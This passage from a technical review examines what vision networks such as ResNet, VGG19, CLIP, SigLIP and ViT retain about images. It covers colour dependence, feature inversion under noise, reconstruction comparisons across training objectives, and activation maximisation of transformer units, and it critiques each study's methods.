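They then trained another ResNet-34 on the same photographs, but also taught it to match the predictions of a network trained on event-camera recordings. Event cameras record changes in brightness but not colour. The new network's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 64.6% on greyscale images, a loss of 5.1 points compared with 11.5 for the earlier network. Since the architecture and photographs were the same, the change in training signal accounts for the halved dependence on colour.

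Removing colour can make a detector less accurate. In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (2022), converting images to greyscale lowered a pedestrian detector's mean average precision from 0.874 to 0.814. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards finding every object without false alarms.

How much colour helps a detector depends on what it has to find. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022) compares detectors on three collections of aerial photographs. On VisDrone, where a car can have any colour, greyscale images worked as well as colour ones. On DOTA, only the largest models made use of colour. On SeaDronesSee, which shows scenes at sea, every model did worse without colour.

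DETR's tolerance of false colours is therefore more likely to come from its categories and training photographs than from detection itself. The behavioural test is consistent with the reconstructions, but it supports a claim only about these two trained models, not about classifiers and detectors in general or about how transformers differ from other networks.

### Recovering an image from damaged features

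In *Readout Representation*, Onoo and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and tested whether the original images could still be recovered. They used four families of vision model: VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014; two sizes of CLIP; three sizes of DINOv2, the 2023 successor to DINO; and SDXL-VAE, an autoencoder, which compresses images and decodes them again.

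They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original features h and the noisy ones. Noise that is independent of the features leaves their covariance with the originals unchanged but raises the variance from Var(h) to Var(h) + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The distance c is then approximately

$$c \approx 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\mathrm{Var}(h)}}$$

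At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features, and at 0.8 it has 24 times.

To recover the image, Onoo and colleagues searched for one whose features were as close as possible to the noisy ones. Each search took 10,000 steps and used a deep image prior, an untrained convolutional network whose weights the search adjusts until its output fits. The network's structure favours smooth, natural-looking pictures, but it hasn't been trained on photographs, so it can't make a stop sign red just because stop signs usually are. The researchers avoided diffusion models because those are trained on photographs and could fill in such details.

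The representation size of an image at a given layer is the largest distance at which the search still succeeds. If x̂<sub>c</sub> is the image recovered from features at distance c, d is the error of the recovered image and τ is a fixed tolerance, then

$$S(x)=\max\{\,c : d(x,\hat x_c)\le\tau\,\}$$

In the lower layers of VGG19, features up to a distance of 0.7 from those of the original image still gave reconstructions within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original pixels. For some photographs, recovery was nearly perfect at a feature distance of 0.8, even in the middle layers. In the deep layers, features had to be much closer to the original's for recovery to work.

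Much of the early tolerance comes from the sheer number of values in those layers. The first layer of VGG19 turns the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph into 3.2 million. Suppose a layer did nothing but hold n copies of every pixel value. Averaging the copies would divide the variance of independent noise by n. When Onoo and colleagues added noise directly to the pixels, the search could remove it up to a distance of 0.32, at which the noise has 1.16 times the variance of the image. With n copies it should therefore cope with 1.16n times the variance, which corresponds to a distance of

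$$c_n = 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1.16\,n}}$$

The last column of the table gives this estimate. The layers are the first in each of VGG19's five groups of convolutional layers.

| Where the noise was added | Values per pixel value (n) | Size measured by Onoo and colleagues | Size expected from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Group 1 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Group 2 | 10.7 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
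| Group 3 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Group 4 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Group 5 | 0.7 | 0.11 | none |

The first group's noise tolerance roughly matches the estimate for copied pixels, which suggests that redundancy is enough to explain it, even though VGG19 doesn't copy pixels. The second and third groups tolerate somewhat more noise than copied pixels would. The fourth group's average is below the estimate, but the results varied so much between photographs (a standard deviation of 0.30) that the gap may mean little. The fifth group has fewer values than the photograph, and its features tolerate less noise than the pixels themselves.

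A small size in a deep layer can have two causes, which the size alone doesn't distinguish. The features may have lost details of the image, in which case even a search from undamaged features fails to come within the tolerance and the size is 0. Or the details may still be there but encoded so compactly that a little noise hides them. The colours recovered from AlexNet's deep layers are a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

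Onoo and colleagues also found larger sizes for photographs that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it got badly wrong, especially in the later layers. They interpret this as a link between redundancy and successful recognition. The comparison covers eight photographs of each kind. The misclassified photographs may also be more cluttered, which would make them harder to reconstruct from any features.

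Images of pure random noise had a size of 0 at every layer. This could be a property of VGG19, but the deep image prior is designed to suppress such fine, irregular patterns, so the search might fail on them whatever the features contained.

The results for transformers are less settled. The search could recover images from heavily damaged features in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, as it could with VGG19. The number of values can't explain the difference between depths in DINOv2, because every block of a vision transformer works with the same number of tokens of the same width. The later blocks must encode the image in a way that makes it harder to recover, at least for this search.

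For CLIP, Onoo and colleagues also report recovery from the lower and middle layers, but many of their reconstructions, at all depths, came out as a single flat colour. These failures more likely come from the search than from CLIP discarding the image in its first blocks, because *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* describes a trained network that reconstructs images from the features of CLIP and other encoders.

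### Does one image have one code?

VGG19 and the transformers are deterministic when in use, so a given photograph always produces the same feature vector. Onoo and colleagues found that a great many other vectors can also be reconstructed into that photograph. They propose calling all of these vectors representations of it, which defines a representation by what can be recovered from it instead of by what caused it.

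Their toy model illustrates the geometry with 100 artificial neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one position along a line and less to positions further away. Each position produces a list of 100 responses, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. Because only position varies, these points form a single curve. Random noise moves a point mostly off the curve rather than along it, so the nearest point on the curve is still close to the original point, and finding it recovers the position.

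The search for an image works in much the same way. It looks for the closest features that an actual image can produce, which discards most of the noise. A representation size of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that every vector within 0.7 of the original decodes to the same picture. The undamaged features of a second, similar photograph may be much closer than that, and a successful inversion turns them into the second photograph. The features can move much further in a random direction than towards another image before the decoded picture changes.

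Recovering the image with an outside search also doesn't show that the network itself tolerates the noise. No photograph would produce most of the noisy vectors, and the next layer of VGG19 must process them without the 10,000-step search that removes the noise. Even if the noise changed the class that VGG19 predicts, the search could still recover the image.

For the green stop sign, the direction of a change in the features matters more than its size. Turning the sign red moves its features towards those of another possible photograph. A layer can tolerate a lot of random noise, yet a small shift in this direction can change the colour completely. Modular inversion makes this kind of error too, because a module with ambiguous input returns an average of plausible features, which shifts the result towards typical objects in typical colours. A large representation size therefore does little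 to prevent the drift seen in DETR.

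## How the training objective changes what can be reconstructed

Most of the networks inverted so far learned from class labels. Training on captions might make a network keep more of an image, or less. Captions can mention colours or weather that ImageNet's labels leave out. But few describe the texture of the road or the outline of a cloud, so matching images with captions rarely requires a network to preserve these details. Tasks that take their targets from the image itself, such as filling in hidden patches, depend on them more.

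### SigLIP and SigLIP 2

Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two encoders that share an architecture and learn from captions. SigLIP learns only by matching images to captions, and SigLIP 2 adds caption writing, self-distillation (the student-teacher loss) and masked prediction (predicting the features of hidden patches). The researchers used the base-size version of each at image sizes of 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels. For every encoder and image size, they trained a separate inverse network of the same design on the 115,000 COCO photographs.

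Each reconstruction's score was the cosine similarity between its vector and the original photograph's, both computed by a third network. That network was the large version of CLIP in one round and the large version of SigLIP 2 in another. SigLIP 2's reconstructions scored higher at all four sizes in both rounds. All the p-values were below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but p-values don't measure the size of the difference.

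Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to SigLIP 2's image-based tasks and say that the two encoders differ only in their training objective. Tschannen and colleagues' description of SigLIP 2's training makes this doubtful. From the start, SigLIP 2 is trained with a text decoder that captions whole images and regions and predicts where a described region is. The decoder's loss has the same weight as the matching loss. Self-distillation and masked prediction begin only in the last 20% of training, with weights of 0.25 and 0.0625 in the base-size models. Captioning is a form of language supervision, so the better reconstructions could come from a fuller use of language as well as from the image-based tasks.

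How the losses act on the patch tokens may matter more than whether they involve language. SigLIP's loss depends on one vector per image, which an attention layer pools from all the patch tokens. SigLIP 2's text decoder uses the patch tokens directly, and its masked prediction loss compares them individually with the teacher's. These losses reward tokens that describe their own part of the image, and an inverse network needs such tokens to reconstruct it.

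The training data differ too. SigLIP learned from the English part of WebLI, Google's collection of web images and their captions. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues took 10% of the pairs from pages in other languages and filtered the data to reduce social biases. They also trained the base-size models on a further 4 billion examples, selected with help from a larger model. Caption language probably has little effect on how well an encoder preserves colours and edges, but the extra training and the selection of examples could well affect this.

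### What the similarity score can miss

A network used to score reconstructions might give higher scores to images reconstructed from models in its own family. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests this on 100 COCO photographs, reconstructed by feature inversion from versions of CLIP and DINO. Each model generally gave the highest similarity scores to images reconstructed with that same model. The images from the ordinary versions of both CLIP and DINO looked like only noise to people.

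This problem is less serious for the comparison of SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained their inverse networks on pixel error, so the reconstructions weren't optimised to score well with either scoring network. SigLIP 2's reconstructions also scored higher when CLIP was the scoring network, even though CLIP's training is closer to SigLIP's.

A more serious limitation is that the score reflects only differences that the scoring network encodes. If CLIP gives a red and a green stop sign similar vectors, a reconstruction with the wrong colour scores almost as well as one with the right colour. The score mainly measures whether a picture's content is still recognisable to CLIP or SigLIP 2. PSNR or SSIM would better test exact colours and edges.

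Allakhverdov and colleagues also rescaled each token to length 1, to suppress outliers that are common in CLIP-style features. This discards the token's length, which is only one of its 768 degrees of freedom but could be important, for instance if an encoder represented contrast by length. The comparison would then disadvantage whichever encoder relied more on length.

The inverse networks received only the last layer's output. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that combining the outputs of a frozen encoder's last several layers gives the decoder fine detail that improves reconstruction. A low score for SigLIP's last layer may therefore mean that this detail is easier to recover a few layers earlier, rather than that the encoder discards it at the start.

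### Image size and the other encoders

Reconstructions improved with the size of the input image, even though the ratio of features to pixel values stayed the same. A 224-pixel image becomes 196 tokens and a 512-pixel image becomes 1,024, but each token still has 768 numbers for a patch of 768 pixel values. Larger images probably reconstruct better because each patch covers a smaller part of the scene, so neighbouring pixels differ less and each token has less detail to represent.

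Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring. The large CLIP model takes images 224 pixels wide, so a 512-pixel reconstruction has to be shrunk before scoring. Shrinking merges about five pixels into one and averages out small errors. This can't explain SigLIP 2's advantage over SigLIP at a given size, but it makes scores at different sizes hard to compare.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also ranked a wider set of encoders. They found that encoders with larger input images scored higher, such as InternViT at 448 pixels, SigLIP 2 at 512 and SAM at 1,024, as did encoders trained on image-based tasks. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* reports the same two trends for CLIP, SigLIP, SAM and InternViT. The table compares the encoders, and its last column gives the number of values in the patch tokens divided by the number of pixel values.

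| Encoder | Training tasks | Image width (pixels) | Features per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (five versions) | matching captions; one version starts from masked prediction | 224 | 1.0 |
| SigLIP | matching captions | 224 to 512 | 1.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | matching and writing captions, self-distillation, masked prediction | 224 to 512 | 1.0 |
| InternViT (two versions) | matching captions, alignment with a language model, distillation | 448 | 1.7 |
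| DINOv2 | self-distillation, masked prediction | 518 | 1.3 |
| SAM | outlining objects | 1,024 | 1.0 |

The ranking doesn't separate the effect of the training task from that of image size, because the encoders trained without captions, SAM and DINOv2, also take the largest images. InternViT also reconstructs well, although its training relies heavily on language, so image-based tasks can't be the only explanation. It may do well because it takes larger images and uses more numbers per patch than CLIP. The ranking includes no network trained on class labels, so it can't show whether training on captions preserves more of an image than training on labels.

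### Colour as a direction in the features

A reconstruction score measures how much of an image an inverse network can recover from the features, but not how the features represent the image. To study the representation, Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for operations on the features that have the same effect as simple edits to the image.

Their first edit swaps the red and blue values of every pixel, which turns a red stop sign blue. They ran 1,024 COCO photographs through SigLIP 2, both as they were and with the colours swapped. Each patch then supplies a pair of tokens, f<sub>k</sub> from the original and f*<sub>k</sub> from the swapped version. The researchers looked for a single matrix Q that turns the first into the second for all patches of all photographs:

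$$Q=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\sum_k\lVert Qf_k-f_k^*\rVert^2$$

The condition QᵀQ = I makes Q orthogonal, which means that it can rotate and reflect tokens but not stretch them. Finding the best such matrix is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Since Q doesn't change the length of a token, minimising the sum is the same as maximising the total of the dot products f*<sub>k</sub> · Qf<sub>k</sub>. A singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one between them, gives the answer:

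$$\sum_k f_k^* f_k^\top = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=UV^\top$$

Swapping the colours twice restores the photograph, so Q should also undo itself, and the researchers adjusted it to satisfy QQ = I.

To test Q, they applied it to the tokens of photographs that neither Q nor the inverse network had seen in training, then passed the result to the inverse network. The pictures looked nearly the same as reconstructions from photographs whose pixels had been swapped. The inverse network had learned only from ordinary photographs, so the unusual colours must come from SigLIP 2's features and not from the network's prior. In the reconstructions from DETR, by contrast, the green stop sign turned red.

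An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a single pixel, swapping red and blue leaves the green value and the sum of red and blue unchanged (eigenvalue 1) and reverses the difference between red and blue (eigenvalue −1). Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a matrix without requiring it to be orthogonal or to undo itself. Its eigenvalues still clustered near 1 and −1, so the pattern is a property of the features and not just of the conditions on Q. Some directions in the token appear to represent the difference between red and blue, and the others are largely unaffected by the swap.

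A second edit multiplies each pixel's blue value by 0.9, so its eigenvalues are 1 for red and green and 0.9 for blue. The corresponding matrix for tokens should also have eigenvalues that are either 1 or smaller than 1 in magnitude, and Allakhverdov and colleagues found that it does. Applying the matrix repeatedly removed more and more blue. After 12 applications, the reconstruction looked almost the same as the photograph with no blue, although 12 multiplications by 0.9 would leave 28% of the blue. The matrix may remove blue faster than the pixel edit does, or the remaining blue may be hard to see.

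The third operation, colourisation, turns the features of a greyscale photograph into those of the colour version. A swap follows a fixed rule, but the same grey could come from many colours, so colourisation requires information about what the patch shows. A linear map did this well for skin, trees, grass, sky and animals of uniform colour, perhaps by, for example, adding green to tokens with a strong "grass" component. If so, the type of surface, like the colour, can be read linearly from a patch token. But the inverse network might supply some of the colour itself, because it was trained on photographs in which grass is green.

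The same matrix works at every position and in every photograph, so SigLIP 2 represents colour in much the same way throughout the image. A high reconstruction score wouldn't establish this, since an inverse network with four transformer blocks could also decode colours stored differently for each kind of object. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* adds a check with vision-language models, which confirmed that swapping colours in the features changes the colours of objects in the reconstruction. These tests all rely on the reconstructed picture, so they show that colour is recoverable and easy to edit, but not that SigLIP 2 uses it to match an image with a caption.

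### Is CLIP easier to invert than a classifier?

Zhang and colleagues used their diffusion-based search to reconstruct 100 ImageNet photographs from the output of CLIP's ViT-B/32, which cuts a 224-pixel image into just 49 patches. The reconstructions were only roughly right, with an SSIM of 0.50 and a PSNR of 13.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the brightness range. A search over pixels did worse, with an SSIM of 0.11 and a PSNR of 5.8 decibels.

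They observe that CLIP is much easier to invert than a classification network at the same depth. When they replaced the search with a trained inversion network, they got 12.0 decibels on 1,024 photographs and observed the same difference. They attribute it to CLIP retaining more of the image because it has to support many tasks, while a classifier discards whatever doesn't help to recognise its classes.

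The paper doesn't name the classifier or give matching figures for it. The classifiers in its other experiments are two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and a base-sized ViT. The closest figures are from the failed search at layer 8 of that ViT, which reached 4.3 decibels and an SSIM of 0.02, but they were measured on 30 photographs with plain backgrounds, not the 100 used for CLIP.

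That failure is also weak evidence that the classifier had lost the image, since the inverse network of Rathjens and colleagues reached 22.2 decibels from the last block of a label-trained ViT-B/16, well above the 13.2 for CLIP. Other searches have trouble with CLIP instead. In *Readout Representation*, for example, many reconstructions from CLIP were a single flat colour. The result of Zhang and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how easily their methods can invert CLIP than of how much of the image CLIP retains.

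### Labels, captions and image-based tasks

SigLIP 2's advantage over SigLIP is compatible with CLIP preserving more detail than a classifier, because captions could require more detail than labels but less than a task such as filling in hidden patches.

However, none of these networks needs most of the photograph for its training task. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits of information, and picking one of CLIP's 400 million training captions takes about 29, while an uncompressed 224×224-pixel photograph takes up 1.2 million bits. The losses don't penalise a network for keeping extra detail, so much of what an inverse network recovers may have survived because nothing in training removed it. That would explain how a label-trained ViT could keep the false green of a stop sign to its last block.

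*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) compares how well images can be reconstructed from three frozen base-size encoders. These are SigLIP 2, which trains on captions, DINOv2, which doesn't, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in the pixels of hidden patches. Decoders trained on them reached an FID, where lower is better, of 0.53 for SigLIP 2, 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.16 for the masked autoencoder. The small difference between SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 suggests that training on captions matters less for reconstruction than training to predict pixels. The masked autoencoder was less accurate at classification, with 68.0% against 79.1% for SigLIP 2, so better reconstruction doesn't imply a more useful encoder.

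In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) applied one inversion method to networks trained on labels and on captions. Their method predicts a rough image from the features, along with how uncertain each part is, and a generative model then refines it. They trained it separately for each of five networks on 68,410 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 4,474 others, all at 512 pixels.

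| Network | Supervision | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Spatial B/16 | captions | 21.81 | 0.154 |
| Swin-B | labels | 21.27 | 0.159 |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 20.78 | 0.171 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | neither | 20.57 | 0.193 |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | captions and image-based tasks | 20.20 | 0.197 |

The two caption-trained networks are at opposite ends of the table, 1.6 decibels apart in PSNR, with the label-trained ones between them. Each pair averages about 21.0 decibels, so the type of supervision doesn't predict the result here. Other differences between the networks could still mask an effect of captions. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, Swin restricts attention to local windows, SigLIP 2 is the large version, and the training images differ.

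No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reconstructed images from label-trained and caption-trained vision transformers matched in size and training images. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) invert CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the base-size DINOv2 at five depths, but they include no label-trained transformer. The missing experiment could build on the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, who trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images. It would need a third network trained on labels for those images, and the same inverse network trained on several layers of each.

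## Images that most excite a unit in a label-trained transformer

Reconstructions show how much of a photograph a layer's features hold as a group, but not what any one unit responds to. Activation maximisation examines a single unit by changing an image until the unit's value is as high as possible. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the method back to 2009. The method gave recognisable pictures for convolutional networks but had little success with vision transformers until Ghiasi and colleagues adapted it in 2022. They worked mainly with a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels and checked the method on 38 variants of the design. They also applied it to CLIP and reported units for concepts such as music and death.

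### From noise to a picture

The search starts from an image of random noise and takes 400 steps. At each step, it makes eight copies of the current image and changes each copy at random. The copies pass through the network up to the chosen layer, where the unit has one value per patch. The search adds up these values, so a pattern counts wherever it appears in the image. It then uses backpropagation, as feature inversion does, to adjust the pixel values in the direction that raises the total.

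Let u<sub>p</sub>(x) be the unit's value at patch p, a<sub>k</sub> the random change made to copy k, and TV the total variation. The search looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big(\sum_p u_p(a_k(x))\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(a_k(x))\Big)$$

The formula printed in the 2022 paper adds the total variation, which would reward noise. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the term as a penalty, so they evidently meant to subtract it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) subtracts it in its objective for the same kind of search, which maximises the sum of several units at once.

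Each copy undergoes three random changes. Jitter moves the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. ColorShift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate random factors between 0.37 and 2.72, then adds a random number between −1 and 1 to each colour. Finally, the procedure adds independent noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 to 0 over the search.

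This last change, which Ghiasi and colleagues call Gaussian smoothing, smooths the objective rather than the image. A unit may respond strongly to one exact arrangement of pixels and hardly at all to slightly different ones. Averaging the unit's response over noisy copies of the image flattens these narrow peaks, so the search tends towards patterns that excite the unit even when the pixels vary a little.

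The weight λ is 0.00005, and the step size falls from 0.1 to 0 over the search. Making one picture takes up to 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 units in the widened part of its feed-forward layers, so making one for every unit could take 38 days on one card.

Ghiasi and colleagues show each picture beside the ImageNet photographs that most excite the unit, along with a map of the unit's value at each patch. The picture for one unit in the fifth block looked like gravel. The validation photograph that most excited this unit showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard.

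### Why random changes replaced tuned penalties

Without any constraint, the search tends to find fine pixel patterns that excite the unit but mean nothing to people. Earlier methods suppressed these patterns with penalties, whose weights researchers had to adjust for each network. DeepInversion (2020) also compared the features of the synthesised image with averages stored in the network's batch normalisation layers, which vision transformers don't have.

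Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Plug-In Inversion* that random changes could largely replace the penalties. They synthesised images for whole classes instead of single units, by lowering the cross-entropy for a chosen class. In one test, they varied the weight of the total variation penalty while synthesising an image of a cash machine from a ResNet-50. This convolutional network had been trained to resist small adversarial changes, which also makes networks easier to invert. Without ColorShift, a low weight gave a noisy image and a high weight gave a blurred one. With ColorShift, the weight made little difference, and the search succeeded even without the penalty.

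Jitter, which shifts the image at random, can replace a smoothness penalty. Suppose a unit responds linearly to a checkerboard of single pixels, with a value of 1 when the squares line up and −1 when the board moves by one pixel. Jitter moves the image by an odd number of pixels about as often as by an even number, so the average response is close to 0 and the search gains almost nothing from drawing the checkerboard. A red area 200 pixels wide still overlaps most of its old position after moving 32 pixels, so its effect survives. Jitter removes the checkerboard's advantage directly, whereas a penalty has to balance smoothness against the unit's response, and the right balance differs between networks.

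ColorShift does something similar for colour. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that the unnatural tints force the search to find meaningful content, because realistic colours alone no longer produce a high score. The resulting pictures have noticeably unnatural colours, which limits what they can show about a unit for stop signs. All the random factors are positive, so a sign redder than its surroundings stays redder in every copy, but its exact hue changes. The picture could therefore show that a colour contrast excites the unit, but it would be weak evidence for a particular shade of red.

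The full Plug-In method also controls the layout. For a 224-pixel image, it starts with a square 28 pixels wide and enlarges it in seven stages. Each stage magnifies the existing picture, adds a border of noise and runs another 400 steps. This places the object near the centre and settles its overall shape before the details.

To compare Plug-In Inversion with DeepDream, an older method that relies on penalties, Ghiasi and colleagues used each to synthesise one image per ImageNet class from a ViT-B/32, then had a range of other networks classify the results. On average, these networks recognised 77.0% of the Plug-In images and 35.2% of the DeepDream images. The ViT-B/32 itself classified both sets perfectly, so a high score from the network used to produce an image does not show that the image is recognisable. For ResMLP, a network with neither attention nor convolution, Plug-In Inversion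 scored slightly lower than DeepDream, at 49.2% against 51.3%.

### Why attention units gave unreadable pictures

Ghiasi and colleagues first tried visualising the numbers in the queries, keys and values. Each token has 768 numbers of each kind, split across the 12 heads. Fine, noise-like patterns dominated the pictures, and pictures from early blocks looked like those from deep blocks. The team got readable pictures when it switched to the 3,072 numbers in the widened part of the feed-forward layer, after the nonlinear function.

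The paper's hypothesis is that crowding causes the difference. A network may need to represent far more than 768 visual properties. Each of the 768 numbers would then have to represent several unrelated properties, and the image that most excites such a unit would mix them all. With 3,072 numbers, the network would have more room to keep the properties apart. In support, the paper reports that pictures for the inputs of the attention layers were roughly meaningful in early blocks, where there may be fewer properties to represent, and got worse with depth.

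The arithmetic of attention suggests another explanation. Queries and keys affect the network only through their dot products. Let R be any rotation of the 64-number vectors in one head. Applying it to both the queries and the keys leaves every dot product unchanged:

$$(QR)(KR)^\top = Q\,RR^\top K^\top = QK^\top$$

The rotated network gives the same output for every image, although each of its query and key units is now a mixture of the old ones. The values can be rotated too, because the linear map after them can undo the rotation. A single unit in the attention step therefore needn't mean anything by itself, however many units there are. In the feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so rotating them would change the output, and individual units have a definite role. The comparison by Ghiasi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations,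 because the feed-forward units differ from the attention units in both respects.

Other vectors of 768 numbers contain units that people can interpret, so width can't be the whole explanation. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined the output of the feed-forward layers, after they narrow the vector back to 768 numbers. The researchers used CLIP to find the word that best fits the photographs that excite each unit. In a label-trained ViT, about 317 units per layer had a match score above the layer's average of roughly 0.17. The recommended cut-off for this labelling method is 0.16. Zhu and Cangelosi also obtained recognisable textures from single coordinates of the tokens in the first five layers of a ViT-B/16, though they found deeper layers harder to interpret.

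Researchers can also visualise features other than single units. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few patterns from a larger learned set. This could help under either explanation, because the autoencoder separates crowded properties and also searches for meaningful directions that don't line up with single units.

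### Textures first, objects later

The images that most excite units in ViT-B/32 show edges and textures for the early blocks, parts of objects for the middle blocks, and whole objects for the deepest blocks. Convolutional networks show the same progression, but their design helps produce it, because a unit in an early layer receives only a small area of the image. A ViT has no such restriction, so it must have learned the progression in training.

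Ghiasi and colleagues support this claim with selected pictures. Dorszewski and colleagues later tested it by counting the labels given to units in four base-size ViTs, one trained on labels, one on captions and two on neither. They used 113,305 real photographs and a list of 20,000 common English words. In all four networks, colours were the most common kind of label in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Labels for objects, animals and plants came to dominate the later layers. The number of different labels roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in an early layer. In the first layer of the label-trained network, 19 units were labelled "green", whereas labels in late layers usually occurred once or twice.

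The counts don't depend on synthesised images, so they support the progression independently. Because the progression also occurs in networks trained without labels, it isn't a product of label supervision. The labels given to individual units are less certain. In a user study of the labelling method, only about 55–80% of its descriptions fitted, and a unit labelled "green" might respond to leaves.

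The image that most excites a unit reflects the entire computation up to that unit, as well as the unit's own weights. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) examines a network that applies one block 12 times instead of using 12 different blocks. For three of its feed-forward units, these images changed from simple repeating textures at the early steps to more structured patterns at the later ones. Three units are only an illustration, but the weights were the same at every step, so the change must come from what the earlier steps had already computed.

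### Local units and the final mixing of tokens

The activation maps come from real photographs, so they can't be artefacts of the search. In most blocks, they follow the outline of whatever the unit responds to, as with the gravel unit. Another unit, in the sixth block, was active on the grass and snow around a wolf but not on the wolf. Patch tokens evidently still represent their own part of the image, although the architecture doesn't require this.

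In the last block, by contrast, a unit that responds to shopping carts has an almost uniform activation map across the photograph, including the patches without a cart. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block spreads information over all the tokens, much as average pooling does at the end of many convolutional networks.

They tested this by applying the classification head, which had previously received only the CLS token, to individual patch tokens. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

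| What the classification head receives | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, intact network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS token, cut off from the patches until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| One patch token, average over all positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| One patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

So a single patch token is enough to identify the class in three out of four photographs, even though the patch may show only sky or grass. The second row is the earlier test with the isolated CLS token. The loss of 5.6 points in that test may mean that the CLS token normally gathers useful information before the last block. The loss could also come from the replacement value. Ghiasi and colleagues computed this value by running the CLS token through the network without any image, so the last block received an unfamiliar input.

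Ghiasi and colleagues show that the final tokens all contain similar information about the class. They infer that the tokens contain roughly the same information overall, but two tokens can lead to the same answer and still differ in many other ways. The reconstructions by Rathjens and colleagues suggest that each token still contains information about its own patch as well as the class.

### Backgrounds without objects

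Units such as the one for grass and snow suggest that the network uses backgrounds. To measure this, Ghiasi and colleagues took ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes, rectangles that mark the labelled object, and blacked out either everything outside the box or everything inside it. The table gives the normalised top-5 accuracies.

| Network | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
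| ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.3% | 93.9% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.6% | 89.6% | 17.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.1% | 86.8% | 15.9% |

The four transformers recognised 28% to 34% of the photographs from the background alone, and the four convolutional networks recognised 16% to 20%. Guessing five classes out of 1,000 would give 0.5%. Removing the background lowered the transformers' accuracy by 3.4 to 5.4 points and the convolutional networks' by 7.0 to 9.3. The transformers seem to make better use of the background or the foreground when the other is missing.

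The boxes don't separate object and background cleanly. A rectangle around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that this leftover background may help the transformers in the object-only test, because they are better at using backgrounds. The background-only test has less of this problem, since the box usually covers the whole object, but the black rectangle reveals the object's position and proportions. A tall, narrow rectangle fits a bottle better than a snake. Both kinds of network can use this clue, so it may raise all the scores without explaining the difference between the networks.

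The photographs also come from the ImageNet training set used to train the networks, so some networks may have learned to associate particular backgrounds with the right answers. ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, so the transformer may be able to memorise more of these associations. Testing the networks on new photographs would show how much of the gap depends on this memorisation.

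Differences in pretraining are a more serious problem for comparing the architectures. Ghiasi and colleagues took the transformers from the software library *ViT PyTorch*, whose documentation says they were trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on the usual 1,000 classes. The convolutional networks came from another library, whose standard versions were trained only on the smaller set. Things that are only background in the smaller set can be labels among the 21,000 classes, so the transformers may recognise backgrounds better because of their training data. The library's example also gives the transformer images 384 pixels wide, which have nearly three times as many pixels as the 224-pixel-wide images that the convolutional networks usually receive. The experiment shows that these eight trained networks differ, but the cause could be architecture, data, image size or a combination.

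### Photographs without fine detail

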